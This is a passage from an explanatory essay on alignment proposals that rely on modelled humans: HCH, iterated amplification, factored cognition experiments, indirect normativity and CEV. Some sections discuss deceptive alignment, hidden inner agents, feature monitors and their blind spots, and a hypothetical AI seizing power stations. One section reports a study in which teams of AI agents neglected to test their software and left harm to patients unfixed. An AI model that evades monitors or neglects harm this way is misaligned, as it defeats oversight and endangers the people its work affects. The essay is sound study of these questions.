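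Cohen and Hutter's reply that no human has taken over the world is weaker when applied to a fast system running in thousands of copies. It also doesn't rule out smaller harms. If Ada would exaggerate a fault to protect her department's budget, an accurate model of her would do the same.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent without having goals, an idea Fornasiere and colleagues also defend. One part would build theories to explain what the system observes, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. Bengio has compared it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

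Suppose a manager writes that the reservoir is safe. An imitator learns that managers write such sentences. The Scientist AI would instead assign probabilities to possible explanations for the sentence, such as that the reservoir is safe or that the manager wants to avoid an inspection. The company could use it to estimate the chance that a plan cuts off the hospital, and reject the plan if that chance is too high.

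This avoids copying the manager's motives, and outcomes such as a hospital without water are easier to check than good judgement in general. But somebody still has to list the harms and decide how much risk is acceptable. Ada's model was attractive partly because she would notice harms that nobody had thought to list. And the design still needs a training method that reliably produces it.

### Checking a model of Ada today

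If the company built its model of Ada from a language model, it could run other tests besides comparing held-back verdicts. It could ask Ada to judge some plans twice, to measure how much of her disagreement with the model comes from her own inconsistency. It could also give the model the same plan in different formats, with and without features of the training data, and see whether its verdict changed.

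A model's internal states can help researchers choose which cues to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that instructions were most likely to revive suppressed behaviour when they put a model in an internal state close to the one it had been in during inoculation. Similarity between internal states predicted the triggers better than similarity between the texts did. But the method requires a known inoculation instruction, which nobody would have for a bad habit that entered the record unnoticed.

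Unlike all these tests, monitoring features inside the network could help the company judge an unfamiliar plan without already knowing the right verdict. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature could sometimes be used to detect a bad training procedure before a model's sampled answers showed anything wrong. This is evidence about the process behind an answer, which a behavioural test could never provide, according to the argument about deceptive alignment.

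The warning covers only the kinds of problems researchers already know how to recognise. They found the feature by comparing a normal model with ones they had made misbehave, so it may not activate when a model goes wrong in other ways. It could miss an inner agent that resembled no character in human writing, or a switch between two honest characters.

It would also give no warning if the model simulated an honest Ada who misjudged the plan. For psychology experiments and surveys, researchers could settle such cases by asking the people themselves. The company can do the same with Ada only when she understands the plan well enough to give a useful answer.

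## Many imitated humans answering one question

Some plans are too large for Ada to understand. A year-long schedule for every pump in the city, for example, has millions of settings, and a perfect model of her would understand it no better than she would. One proposal is to let the modelled Ada delegate parts of the job to copies of herself.

Paul Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a man, Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another, and so on. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes presented this as one model of a good answer, the answer a person would give with more thought and resources.

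The idea is easier to follow one level at a time. Write H(q) for the answer a human gives to question q alone, and H(q, M) for the answer she gives when she can put questions to M. Then

$$\mathrm{HCH}_0(q)=H(q),\qquad \mathrm{HCH}_n(q)=H(q,\ \mathrm{HCH}_{n-1})$$

At level 0 the human works alone. At level 1 she has helpers who work alone, and at level 2 her helpers have helpers. HCH is the limit as the level n grows without bound. Nobody can build it, but a real system might approximate it.

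The definition is useful only if Hugh passes on smaller questions than the one he was asked. If he passed every question on unchanged, a tree of any finite depth would return whatever the unaided Hugh at the bottom said. In an infinite tree, any answer would fit the definition. For example, if the machine answered "42", Hugh would repeat it, and the machine would then be correctly imitating Hugh.

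### Training a network to replace the tree

Iterated amplification is a plan for training a network towards HCH without running an enormous tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the cycle:

1. A human receives a question and splits it into smaller ones. The current network answers those, and the human combines its answers into one. This is amplification, because the human and the network together can do more than either alone.
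2. The network trains to predict the combined answer directly from the original question. This step is usually called distillation.
3. The improved network takes over as the helper, and the cycle repeats.

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers with access to a model M. Each round then aims at

$$M_{t+1}\approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_t)$$

If the first network copied the human exactly and every later round were exact too, the network after n rounds would be HCHₙ. In practice the first network answers at random, so the human does all the work of answering until the network has learned some easy answers.

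A real human would be too slow to supply all this training data, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers. The training process therefore includes a learned model of the human.

The method was tested on five puzzles. In one, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the network has to predict where an item ends up after, for example, 40 shuffles. That question can be split into two smaller ones: where the item is after 20 shuffles, and where an item starting from that place would be after 20 more. The network learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

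The "human" in these experiments was a short program with a built-in method for splitting each puzzle. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

They also point out that the trained network learns to predict the tree's answers but may reach them in a completely different way. Even a good argument for trusting a tree of Adas would therefore not automatically apply to the network that replaces it. In the version Hubinger describes, the human and model also inspect the model together whenever it changes, as a safeguard.

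### Ada splits up a plan

Suppose the planner proposes to switch off the northern pumps at midnight and supply the district from a reservoir on the hill. Ada sits at the top of a small tree and puts three questions to copies of herself:

- Will the district have water all night?
- How much money does the plan save?
- What could go wrong that the plan does not mention?

The first copy asks her own helpers for facts and learns that the reservoir will hold 700 cubic metres at midnight, the district uses 150 an hour, and the pumps come back on at 4 a.m. By then the district will have used 600, so she answers "yes". The second copy reports a saving of £400 a night. The third says that a large fire would drain the reservoir early. Ada decides that the saving is worth the small risk and approves the plan.

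Most of this is arithmetic and looking things up, but the final decision is a judgement about what matters. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. They split the question into usefulness, cost and risk, and split each of those again. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks to accept, and they hope the network will learn these judgements along with the skill.

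The tree can go wrong even if every copy does her job well. Suppose the second copy calculated the saving assuming that the pumps stay off until electricity gets cheaper at 6 a.m. On that schedule the reservoir runs dry at 4.40. Each copy answered her question correctly for the schedule she had in mind, but Ada sees only "yes" and "£400". To catch the problem, she would have to think to ask whether both answers assumed the same schedule.

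### Simpler questions for the same workers

HCH resembles Dennett's team of homunculi, because both replace one capable worker with many who have smaller jobs. But Dennett's workers get less intelligent at each level, until the last ones are simple enough for a circuit to replace. In HCH, every worker is a complete human, and only the questions get simpler. The copy of Ada who looks up the size of the reservoir still has all of her abilities, though the task uses hardly any of them.

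HCH divides up the work of reaching an answer, which may take more time and memory than one person has, but it doesn't break Ada's character into simpler parts. At every node, it assumes a person who wants to help, reports honestly, can notice a badly framed question and knows what to ask next. Dennett would say that HCH assumes the same intelligence at every node without explaining any of it.

That description is fair, but it isn't a reason to reject the proposal. People can rely on a part they can't explain if they have good evidence about it, and Ada's colleagues have years of evidence about her. HCH also makes it easier to meet one of the water company's original assumptions, that Ada can judge the plan. It might even make the model of her more accurate, since "How much does the reservoir hold?" resembles the questions in her record more than a bizarre year-long schedule does. But the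 tree doesn't show that her judgement is good or that no inner agent is steering the model, and both assumptions now apply to every copy.

Dennett wants parts that understand nothing, because then no understanding is left to explain, but such parts would be dangerous in HCH. The reason to trust the tree is that a sensible person sits at each node. Her good sense helps only if she understands enough of the task to use it, and she understands less as the tree divides the task more finely.

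### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky made this tension the first of his objections to Christiano's plan. He adapted a thought experiment by Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces fluent replies by following written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, a computer that follows such rules doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand Chinese, but he argues that if the room orders a meal, the man's own taste in food has no effect on the order. By the same reasoning, the room wouldn't be kind just because the man is.

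In an earlier conversation, Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass messages, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, a person's alignment covers only what that person understands, so if the bureaucracy understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions don't carry over to it.

Yudkowsky asked whether a system of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each worker was clever but started out knowing only arithmetic, could learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stopped existing. Hessian-free optimisation trains a neural network using the curvature of its error, without writing out the full table of curvatures, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let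 someone without calculus use the method in a design. He could imagine the workers succeeding only as a trained dog might operate a computer, by moving symbols that meant nothing to them. The invention would then come from the program they were running, which nobody would have aligned.

Christiano replied that he had never claimed that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He said misalignment results from particular processes that optimise for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He conceded that aligned workers could still together carry out a misaligned search, which would put the plan "back to square one".

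This argument is better than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but it depends heavily on the second step. Somebody has to know that the combination contains no harmful search, and workers who can't see the whole will have trouble checking. One commenter on the exchange objected that Christiano was "passing the alignment buck" to the method for combining the pieces, which seemed just as hard to align as anything else. If the commenter is right, the approach clearly just moves the alignment problem to that method.

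### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

Much depends on how long each worker has. Christiano asked another commenter whether 100,000 scientists working one after another, for a week each, could match one scientist with a year. The commenter thought they probably could, because a week is long enough to absorb what the others have found and add to it, but expected scientists with only ten minutes each to become "human transistors". Christiano answered that a group can handle an idea that no member holds in full. For instance, if a theory has two conditions, one person can track the first while another tracks the second.

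Christiano has guessed that ten levels of people, each with one day to work and ten questions to ask people on the next level down, could get from no calculus to something like general relativity. That is about a billion days of work, and he admits that most people are less optimistic.

He told Yudkowsky that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. In 2018 he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two that people could split up such tasks without acting as transistors. Asked about them two years later, he said he was happy with progress on some easier physics problems, but it had been much slower than he had hoped.

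Such experiments can show whether people who each know little about a problem can solve it together, as long as somebody else knows the right answer. They provide less evidence about whether the people's good intentions carry over to the tree as a whole. Somebody would have to judge the tree's answers to find that out, and HCH is meant for questions whose answers nobody can judge without help.

Yudkowsky illustrates the lack of an outside standard with the game of Go. The program AlphaGo improved through a cycle much like amplification. It searched ahead for good moves, then trained a network to predict what the search would find. But the rules of Go determine who wins, so the training always had an outside measure of success. Without that measure, developers could start with a Go network that plays slightly better when it runs for longer. They could train a second network to predict the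 first's output after 100 steps, run the second for longer still, and repeat. The play could never become better than the moves the first network would eventually settle on, and nothing in the cycle would check whether those moves win games.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for as long as she likes. He expects people who think long enough to reach good enough answers, which is another assumption about the human.

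### How often every answer is right

Even without any bad intentions or misunderstandings, large trees give ordinary mistakes many chances to occur. If each person asks k questions and there are n levels below the top, the number of people in the tree is

$$N=1+k+k^2+\dots+k^n=\frac{k^{n+1}-1}{k-1}$$

If each of N people is right with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is rᴺ. When each person above the bottom level puts three questions to three other people, a tree with three levels below the top has 40 people. If each person is right 99 per cent of the time, all 40 are right about 67 per cent of the time. With six levels below the top, the tree has 1,093 people, and they are all right about once in 59,000 attempts.

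Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect in their puzzles. At each depth, the assisted system was slightly less accurate than its helper was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from the helper.

Voting can prevent many of these errors. Suppose three people answer every question, using the same answers from below, and the majority wins. The majority is wrong only if two of the three make the same mistake, which happens about three times in 10,000, compared with once in 100 for one person.

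| Levels below the top | Questions in the tree | All right, one person each | All right, majority of three | All right, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 98.8% | 99.96% |
| 6 | 1,093 | 0.002% | 72% | 98.9% |

These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently, but the workers in HCH are copies of one person. If Ada underestimates the risk of drought, all the copies will too, and they will vote for the same wrong answer. If just one answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that every copy would make, no amount of voting can raise the six-level tree above about 34 per cent. A mixture of different people would share fewer mistakes, but the designers would need a reason to trust each of them.

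### When a wrong answer gets caught

The requirement that every answer be right is also stricter than necessary, because Ada might notice that a copy has told her something absurd. Let e be the chance that a person makes a mistake of her own, and let c be the chance that a wrong answer from below goes unnoticed and spoils hers. The error rate at the top of n levels is then at most

$$e_n\le e+k\,c\,e_{n-1}$$

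If kc is less than 1, the error rate never rises above e/(1 − kc), however deep the tree is. With three questions each and a 1 per cent chance of a fresh mistake, catching nine in ten wrong answers keeps the error rate at the top below 1.5 per cent. If people catch only half, the bound is 32 per cent at six levels, and each further level raises it by about half. People who catch more than two in three, the threshold for three questions each, can work in a tree of any depth.

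Ada has a fair chance of catching a wrong answer such as "the reservoir holds seven cubic metres". She is much less likely to catch one that a clever process has designed to convince her, and for such answers c could be close to 1. In the reservoir example, no answer was wrong in itself, so she would have had no error to catch.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied whether real people can work this way, an idea it called factored cognition. Ought (2018) described a web app called Relay, in which participants took turns improving a shared piece of work under a strict time limit, such as ten minutes each. In other experiments, people with full information and no time limit answered the less interesting sub-questions so that the other participants could concentrate on the ones that would test the idea.

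Some work split up cleanly. *Solving math problems by relay*, an account of one of these experiments, describes a puzzle that clearly needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that code in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

A later experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Participants then judged single steps, and the method accepted the original claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

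People who saw the claim alone guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 other true claims. But the researchers chose the scoring rule after seeing the results, and two other rules they report classified 59 and 55 per cent correctly.

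They had expected that several judges per step would smooth out occasional errors. Instead, the judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. Even for claims that the experts had deliberately made false, the average judgement was usually above 50 per cent, a shared mistake that voting can't remove.

Many of the failures came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation showed this. Under one of the scoring rules, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ada has the same difficulty noticing the question about the pumps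 that she did not think to ask.

The experiment was small, and its participants were strangers judging short texts. Supporters of factored cognition never expected a few people to solve very hard problems this way without further techniques, such as having a machine do some of the splitting. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a much larger tree could do, but they are evidence that splitting even a one-page review can lose information that a reader of the whole page would have.

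### Wentworth's objection

The researcher John Wentworth thinks the history of human organisations is stronger evidence against the idea. Companies and governments already divide large problems among many people, and they often do it badly. Since the workers in HCH imitate humans, Wentworth expects the tree to have the same difficulties.

One of these is that persuasive messages spread whether or not they are true, even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions. Suppose somebody far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument for this is gripping enough, each person passes it up to the next. If each person asks three questions, a tree with twenty levels has about 3.5 billion people at the bottom. If only one in a million of them sent such a message, about 3,500 messages would start upwards, and the one that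 reached the top would be the most persuasive.

Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying too much on human organisations. In economic theory, much of the waste in firms and markets comes from people wanting different things. Copies of one person want the same thing, and in principle the tree has unlimited free labour to spend on coordination. Christiano and colleagues had already argued along similar lines that the copies have no office politics, can work one after another, and don't have to be efficient. If ten agents together do even slightly better than one, the network has something to learn from.

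Wentworth answered that groups with shared goals still have trouble finding out who knows what and whose work is helping. Wentworth had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who were broadly on the same side, and they still had many coordination problems. Someone else gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, yet spent hours each week negotiating over who could do what. They eventually agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. The arguments largely stopped, because each person could tell from the price how much their outing burdened the others.

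Wei Dai was not persuaded that this would matter with unlimited free labour, and asked why that labour and shared goals would not be enough. Another commenter suggested that most of the tree could work on incentives and oversight. Wentworth replied that designing those well seemed about as hard as aligning an AI.

The dispute is partly about how much shared goals help, and experiments on language models can test that because a team of agents running on the same model is closer to a tree of copies than any company is.

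### Nine agents on one model

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a project manager divided a job among eight coders. All nine ran on the same Anthropic model and worked towards the same goals.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, because 28 patients out of 100 in the test group had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

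Teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on another.

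The researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients and, when they did discover this, less likely to fix it. They tended to treat the problem as outside their part of the job. Across all five models, the single agent outperformed teams on the sepsis task by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours appeared on the news task but explained the gap less well.

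This is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. It counts against the view that shared goals are enough to make a group behave as well as its members. It only partly answers Wei Dai, because nine agents fall far short of unlimited labour. The study also covers only Claude models, which are not imitations of particular people. They wrote parts of a program, whereas the copies in HCH answer questions.

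Other work supports Yudkowsky's more general point. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jones and colleagues showed that an attacker can combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them could reliably do alone.

The researchers had agents review one another's code, told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system, and gave the team a group chat, but none of these obvious remedies worked reliably. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file.

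That coder could read the whole program because it was small enough for a single agent to have written. The water company could likewise put one Ada in charge of the entire plan for the northern pumps, and she would probably notice that they come back on at two different times. She could not do the same for a year's schedule of every pump in the city, the kind of plan the company needed a tree for.

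## Leaving the unsolved questions to the modelled human

A tree of Adas can help her find out what a plan would do, but whether she approves of the result still depends on what she already values. She may never have decided how much one village's water is worth compared with lower bills for a whole city. Some proposals leave questions like this to the modelled human too. Their designers rely on an imitated person to work out what the AI should value or how to align it.

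### A goal that depends on what someone would decide

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave this idea an exact form. "Indirect normativity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means describing a process that would identify the right goal instead of describing the goal itself. With Ada as the person, the definition goes roughly like this:

1. The designers make a very detailed record of Ada, for example by scanning her brain. They define H as the simplest program that would produce the same record.
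2. They define T, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. They define U as the number between 0 and 1 that H would enter after using T for as long as she liked.
4. They give a real AI the goal of making U as large as possible.

The AI's actions in the real world affect U because the simulated Ada can use T to work out what they are and then score them.

The AI only has to estimate what number Ada would enter, so nobody has to run the simulation, and the estimate can be uncertain. Suppose the AI is considering whether to seize the city's power stations to run more computers. It thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that Ada would score this at 0 and a 5 per cent chance that she would score it at 1, so the expected score is 0.05. If it expects a score of about 0.8 for leaving the power stations alone, it will leave them alone, even though it has no idea what Ada would conclude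 about most of ethics.

The definition specifies which person does the reflecting, what equipment she has and how her answer reaches the AI. It leaves everything else to her, including working out what is good, understanding the AI well enough to steer it with a single number, and keeping her own values from changing for the worse in the meantime. Christiano's *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a short account of the idea from the same year, justifies this by arguing that people who face a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and can leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

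Christiano did not recommend building this AI. He wrote that its goal was the first precise one he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but that it was not an adequate solution. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* takes the same approach further. It defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it after ideal reflection, then argues that people can also leave understanding decision theory to an AI, including what it means to choose an action for its expected results.

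### What readers thought would go wrong

One reader questioned whether the AI could reason about Ada at all. Suppose the designers supplied only a hash of her brain scan, a scrambled code like the one the newspaper columnist printed, and defined H by a search for the scan that produces it. The goal would be the same, but an AI that could not break the code would know nothing about her. Christiano had suggested that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or just ask them. The reader wondered how anyone would answer when nobody knows how to formally define a word like "torture". Others worried that the AI might use up the world's resources calculating U before it learned that Ada would object.

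Others doubted that Ada would cope. A person shut in a box for life with one moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, might become mentally ill after ten years or answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would start by making herself a very pleasant place to work and creating a community of colleagues. But then one person has to design a society and protect everyone in it from bad changes in their values before she can start on the question. She might also never start, since the same computer could supply endless entertainment.

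Ada's loyalties could change too. Christiano wrote that discovering he was in a hypothetical situation would change his view of how much hypothetical people matter. If Ada reacted the same way, she might instruct the AI to serve her simulated friends at the expense of everyone outside the simulation.

Mitchell Porter made an objection much like the homunculus objection in philosophy of mind. In *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, he reduced the plan to a line of pseudocode with two functions. One makes a model of a researcher, and the other asks the model to work out how to build a friendly AI. All the difficult work is inside the two functions. Porter wanted people to do that work directly, by finding out how humans make decisions, improving that procedure by its own standards, and building the result into an AI.

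The reply was that nobody had a promising way to start on the direct problem. That is a fair reason to work on the indirect one, but it doesn't show that the simulated researcher would do any better. Porter's plan also has a gap, because somebody has to decide which changes to how a person makes decisions are improvements.

### If we could find a solution, an imitation of us could too

The best defence of leaving the problem to imitated people comes from the debate about HCH, the tree of humans who consult one another. The argument is that if human researchers could plausibly solve alignment, a reliable imitation of them with more time and more helpers would solve it too. Using the imitation loses nothing, because if it would fail, the researchers would probably have failed anyway.

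This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know what the solution looks like. It also answers part of Porter's complaint, since an imitation only has to be as good as the people who would otherwise do the work. But it relies on four premises:

1. A solution is within human reach.
2. The imitation is reliable, so it reasons as the researchers would.
3. It has enough time, and finishes before somebody builds a dangerous AI.
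4. Nothing corrupts its thinking along the way.

In the first premise, "we could find a solution" may mean that humanity could find one over fifty years, with new AI systems to experiment on, young researchers who disagree with their teachers, and failures that expose bad theories. A copy of today's researchers has none of these unless somebody supplies them. Christiano imagines a computer that could simulate any laboratory, which no real computer could do.

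Reliability is hardest to establish for long reflection. Nobody has observed Ada after fifty years of thinking about a single problem, and the system cannot ask the real Ada what she would do then, because she has not been through it. The commenter who proposed this defence suggested splitting the reflection into two-week stretches. An imitated researcher works for two weeks, writes down her best ideas and stops. A fresh copy reads the notes, works for another two weeks and passes on improved notes. Whenever the system is unsure what a copy would write, it can give the same notes to the real researcher, who needs only two weeks to answer. A million rounds would amount to about 38,000 years of work, although each copy would spend part of her two weeks catching up.

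Those notes could also spread corruption. Suppose reading a very sad message makes the reader write another very sad message. Once one copy writes such a message, every later copy receives one and passes one on. Such a pattern is most dangerous when it corrects itself, so that a slightly more cheerful copy still writes something sadder than she would have otherwise. Other patterns could exaggerate ordinary human weaknesses. A copy who prefers elegant theories might pass on a slightly too elegant one, and her successor, who has the same taste, might make it even more elegant.

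Real researchers can get stuck too, but they take far fewer steps. Suppose the chance of getting permanently stuck in any two weeks is one in 10,000. The chance is then about 12 per cent over a fifty-year research programme, but getting stuck is practically certain over a million two-week rounds. Real researchers also remember far more than they write down, and disagree with colleagues who have different weaknesses. The designers could get some of that variety by imitating a whole community. They could not safely imitate the whole world, because somebody in it might build a dangerous AI, and the system would then predict what that AI would write.

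Michael Cohen proposed imitating humans directly. Wei Dai argued that a safe imitation would probably come too late, because it has to reproduce a person's values and judgement accurately, including details that are useless for most tasks, while a dangerous AI needs to understand people only as well as its goals require. Cohen replied that an imitator has to predict people only in the situations it will actually face, whereas an AI that makes plans also has to consider situations that never happen. He agreed that learning chess takes far less data than learning to imitate a person, but thought that an AI could not take over the world without a good model of how people would respond.

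These points don't refute the defence, but they show that the "imitation of us" has to be very close to us and work in circumstances very close to ours. The further the designers depart from those circumstances to make the imitation faster or cleverer, the less they can learn from comparing it with real researchers.

### What Ada would want if she knew everything

If the imitation were perfect and the question were about values, the plan would be to do whatever Ada would want after enough reflection. Philosophers have studied this idea for over a century as a theory of what is good for a person.

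Several philosophers proposed that something is good for a person if an ideal version of her would advise her to pursue it. This accounts for mistaken desires, such as wanting to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. The theory uses the ideal version's advice rather than its desires because the two can differ. If she wants to see a film, it is good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would have no need to, since she would already know. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares these theories with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal for AI that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the AI would do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would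 then agree.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. An ideal adviser has to know what every life open to her would be like, and the philosopher David Sobel thinks some lives can be understood only by living them. Living one can also spoil her for another. For example, somebody who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a particular first kiss would have been like for her. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but that creates problems of its own. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four objections from Sobel's paper, which look like this for Ada:

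| Objection | What happens to Ada | Proposed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Too many voices | Fully informed versions of her at 40 and at 60 give conflicting advice. | Let many versions vote and bargain, as in a parliament. |
| Memory | When her memories return, she judges each life from a viewpoint she did not have while living it. | Give each member of the parliament a single life, so that nobody has to forget anything. |
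| Madness | Forgetting and remembering so many lives drives her insane. | The same. |
| Better off dead | After such a perfect existence, she thinks her ordinary life is not worth living. | Have her judge the ordinary life by itself, not as a loss compared with her own. |

The parliament comes from Bostrom and the last reply from Yudkowsky, who noted that people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. The replies help, but each adds a decision for the designers. If most possible lives would drive Ada mad, and the parliament were chosen at random, most of its members would be mad, so somebody has to choose them. One reader pointed out that if the members ceased to exist when the debate ended, they might prolong it for ever.

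Yudkowsky's answer to the memory objection also involves a choice. He observed that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he wanted to judge the addict's life by his own present values, not by the addict's desires. Most people would agree about heroin, but a young engineer might reject becoming religious or having children for the same reason, and many people who have done those things would say that she doesn't yet understand what she is rejecting.

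### Choosing the conditions for reflection

Suppose Ada has to decide whether to build a reservoir that would lower everyone's water bills but flood a village. Before deciding, she spends a year living in the village and a year with a family that cannot pay for its water. If her first year affects how she sees the second, she may oppose the reservoir if she starts in the village and support it if she starts with the family, even though she learns the same facts either way. A company that told its AI to do "what Ada would want after reflection" would have to choose the order, and that choice would partly decide whether the village is flooded.

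David Enoch has argued that if our desires determine what is good for us, there is no good reason to idealise them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the argument with a watch. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery could not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, improving the conditions under which Ada reflects seems to make sense only if there is a right answer that does not depend on her reflection.

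Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester would vary the order of the flavours and have the person rinse their mouth between spoonfuls. This makes sense even if only their taste determines which flavour is best for them, because it gives them an accurate impression of each one. In the same way, the designers can rule out any conditions for reflection that leave Ada with a false picture of her options, so their choice of conditions doesn't have to be arbitrary.

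That rules out a lot, but not everything, since both of Ada's years gave her accurate impressions and still led to different decisions. Rinsing her mouth works because the taste of one ice cream fades, while a year in a village about to be flooded may permanently change what she cares about. Sobel concedes that several philosophers, including J. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and himself, did not see how one person could get an accurate forecast of every life open to her. According to Norlin (1995), Rosati adds that what is good for a person has to connect with what she cares about, which is a problem if full information would turn her into someone very different. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self can reasonably want her ordinary self to want only what the informed self could reliably explain to her.

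The problem would disappear if every careful process of reflection led to the same values. Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* argued that fully rational people would agree about what to want. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith now thinks the book gave the wrong answer about how reason can criticise a person's basic desires, though he believes a better one is available. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* makes a less ambitious claim, that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics say. Joe Carlsmith is more doubtful. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he thinks no imagined version of a person is authoritative by itself, though people can choose how much authority to give each version's conclusions.

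Supporters of extrapolation can reasonably answer, as *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* does, that an AI doesn't need a perfect definition of the good, only a method that gets close enough for people to live well. Most set-ups would probably lead to the conclusion that the AI should not poison the city. But "close enough" needs a standard. If there is a right answer independent of Ada's reflection, somebody has to know whether the set-up leads towards it. If there isn't, the set-up partly determines the answer. Either way, the designers have to make a value judgement before the modelled human starts to think.

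### Philosophy at high speed

Wei Dai has two worries about relying on human reflection, and both apply even if the copy is perfect. The first is that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Ada is sensible in her ordinary life as an engineer with colleagues and a boss, but nobody knows whether she would still be sensible after learning that she was a simulation, that thousands of copies of her existed and that her next answer would decide what happened to everyone alive. An exact copy would do whatever she would do in that situation. Most tests of a model of Ada would miss this problem because they compare the model with her under ordinary conditions.

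His other worry is that people don't know what their ultimate values are, how to find out, or how to recognise the right answer if they saw it. Some think they know and are wrong. A system built from such people could improve at everything else much faster than at moral philosophy, and would then have enormous power but no clear purpose for it.

Decision theory shows how little extra thinking time can help if the modelled human starts with a mistaken view. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts £1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box, which visibly contains £1,000. People who take both argue that the million is already there or not, so taking the second box gains them £1,000 either way. They nearly always leave with only £1,000, while those who take just the closed box nearly always leave with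 £1 million. Wei Dai thinks taking both is a mistake, but most professional decision theorists apparently favour it. If he is right, running a thousand copies of a typical expert would produce a thousand times as many papers defending the mistake, and copies of Wei Dai would do the same if he is wrong.

Philosophy sometimes makes progress, and its methods might work faster with more people. But anyone relying on this would need to know which conditions produced past progress and whether the imitation reproduces them. Philosophers have no accepted account of how their subject advances. After reflecting for 38,000 years, an imitation might reach conclusions that are wise, or wrong but well defended, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

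### Whether a frozen copy can keep learning

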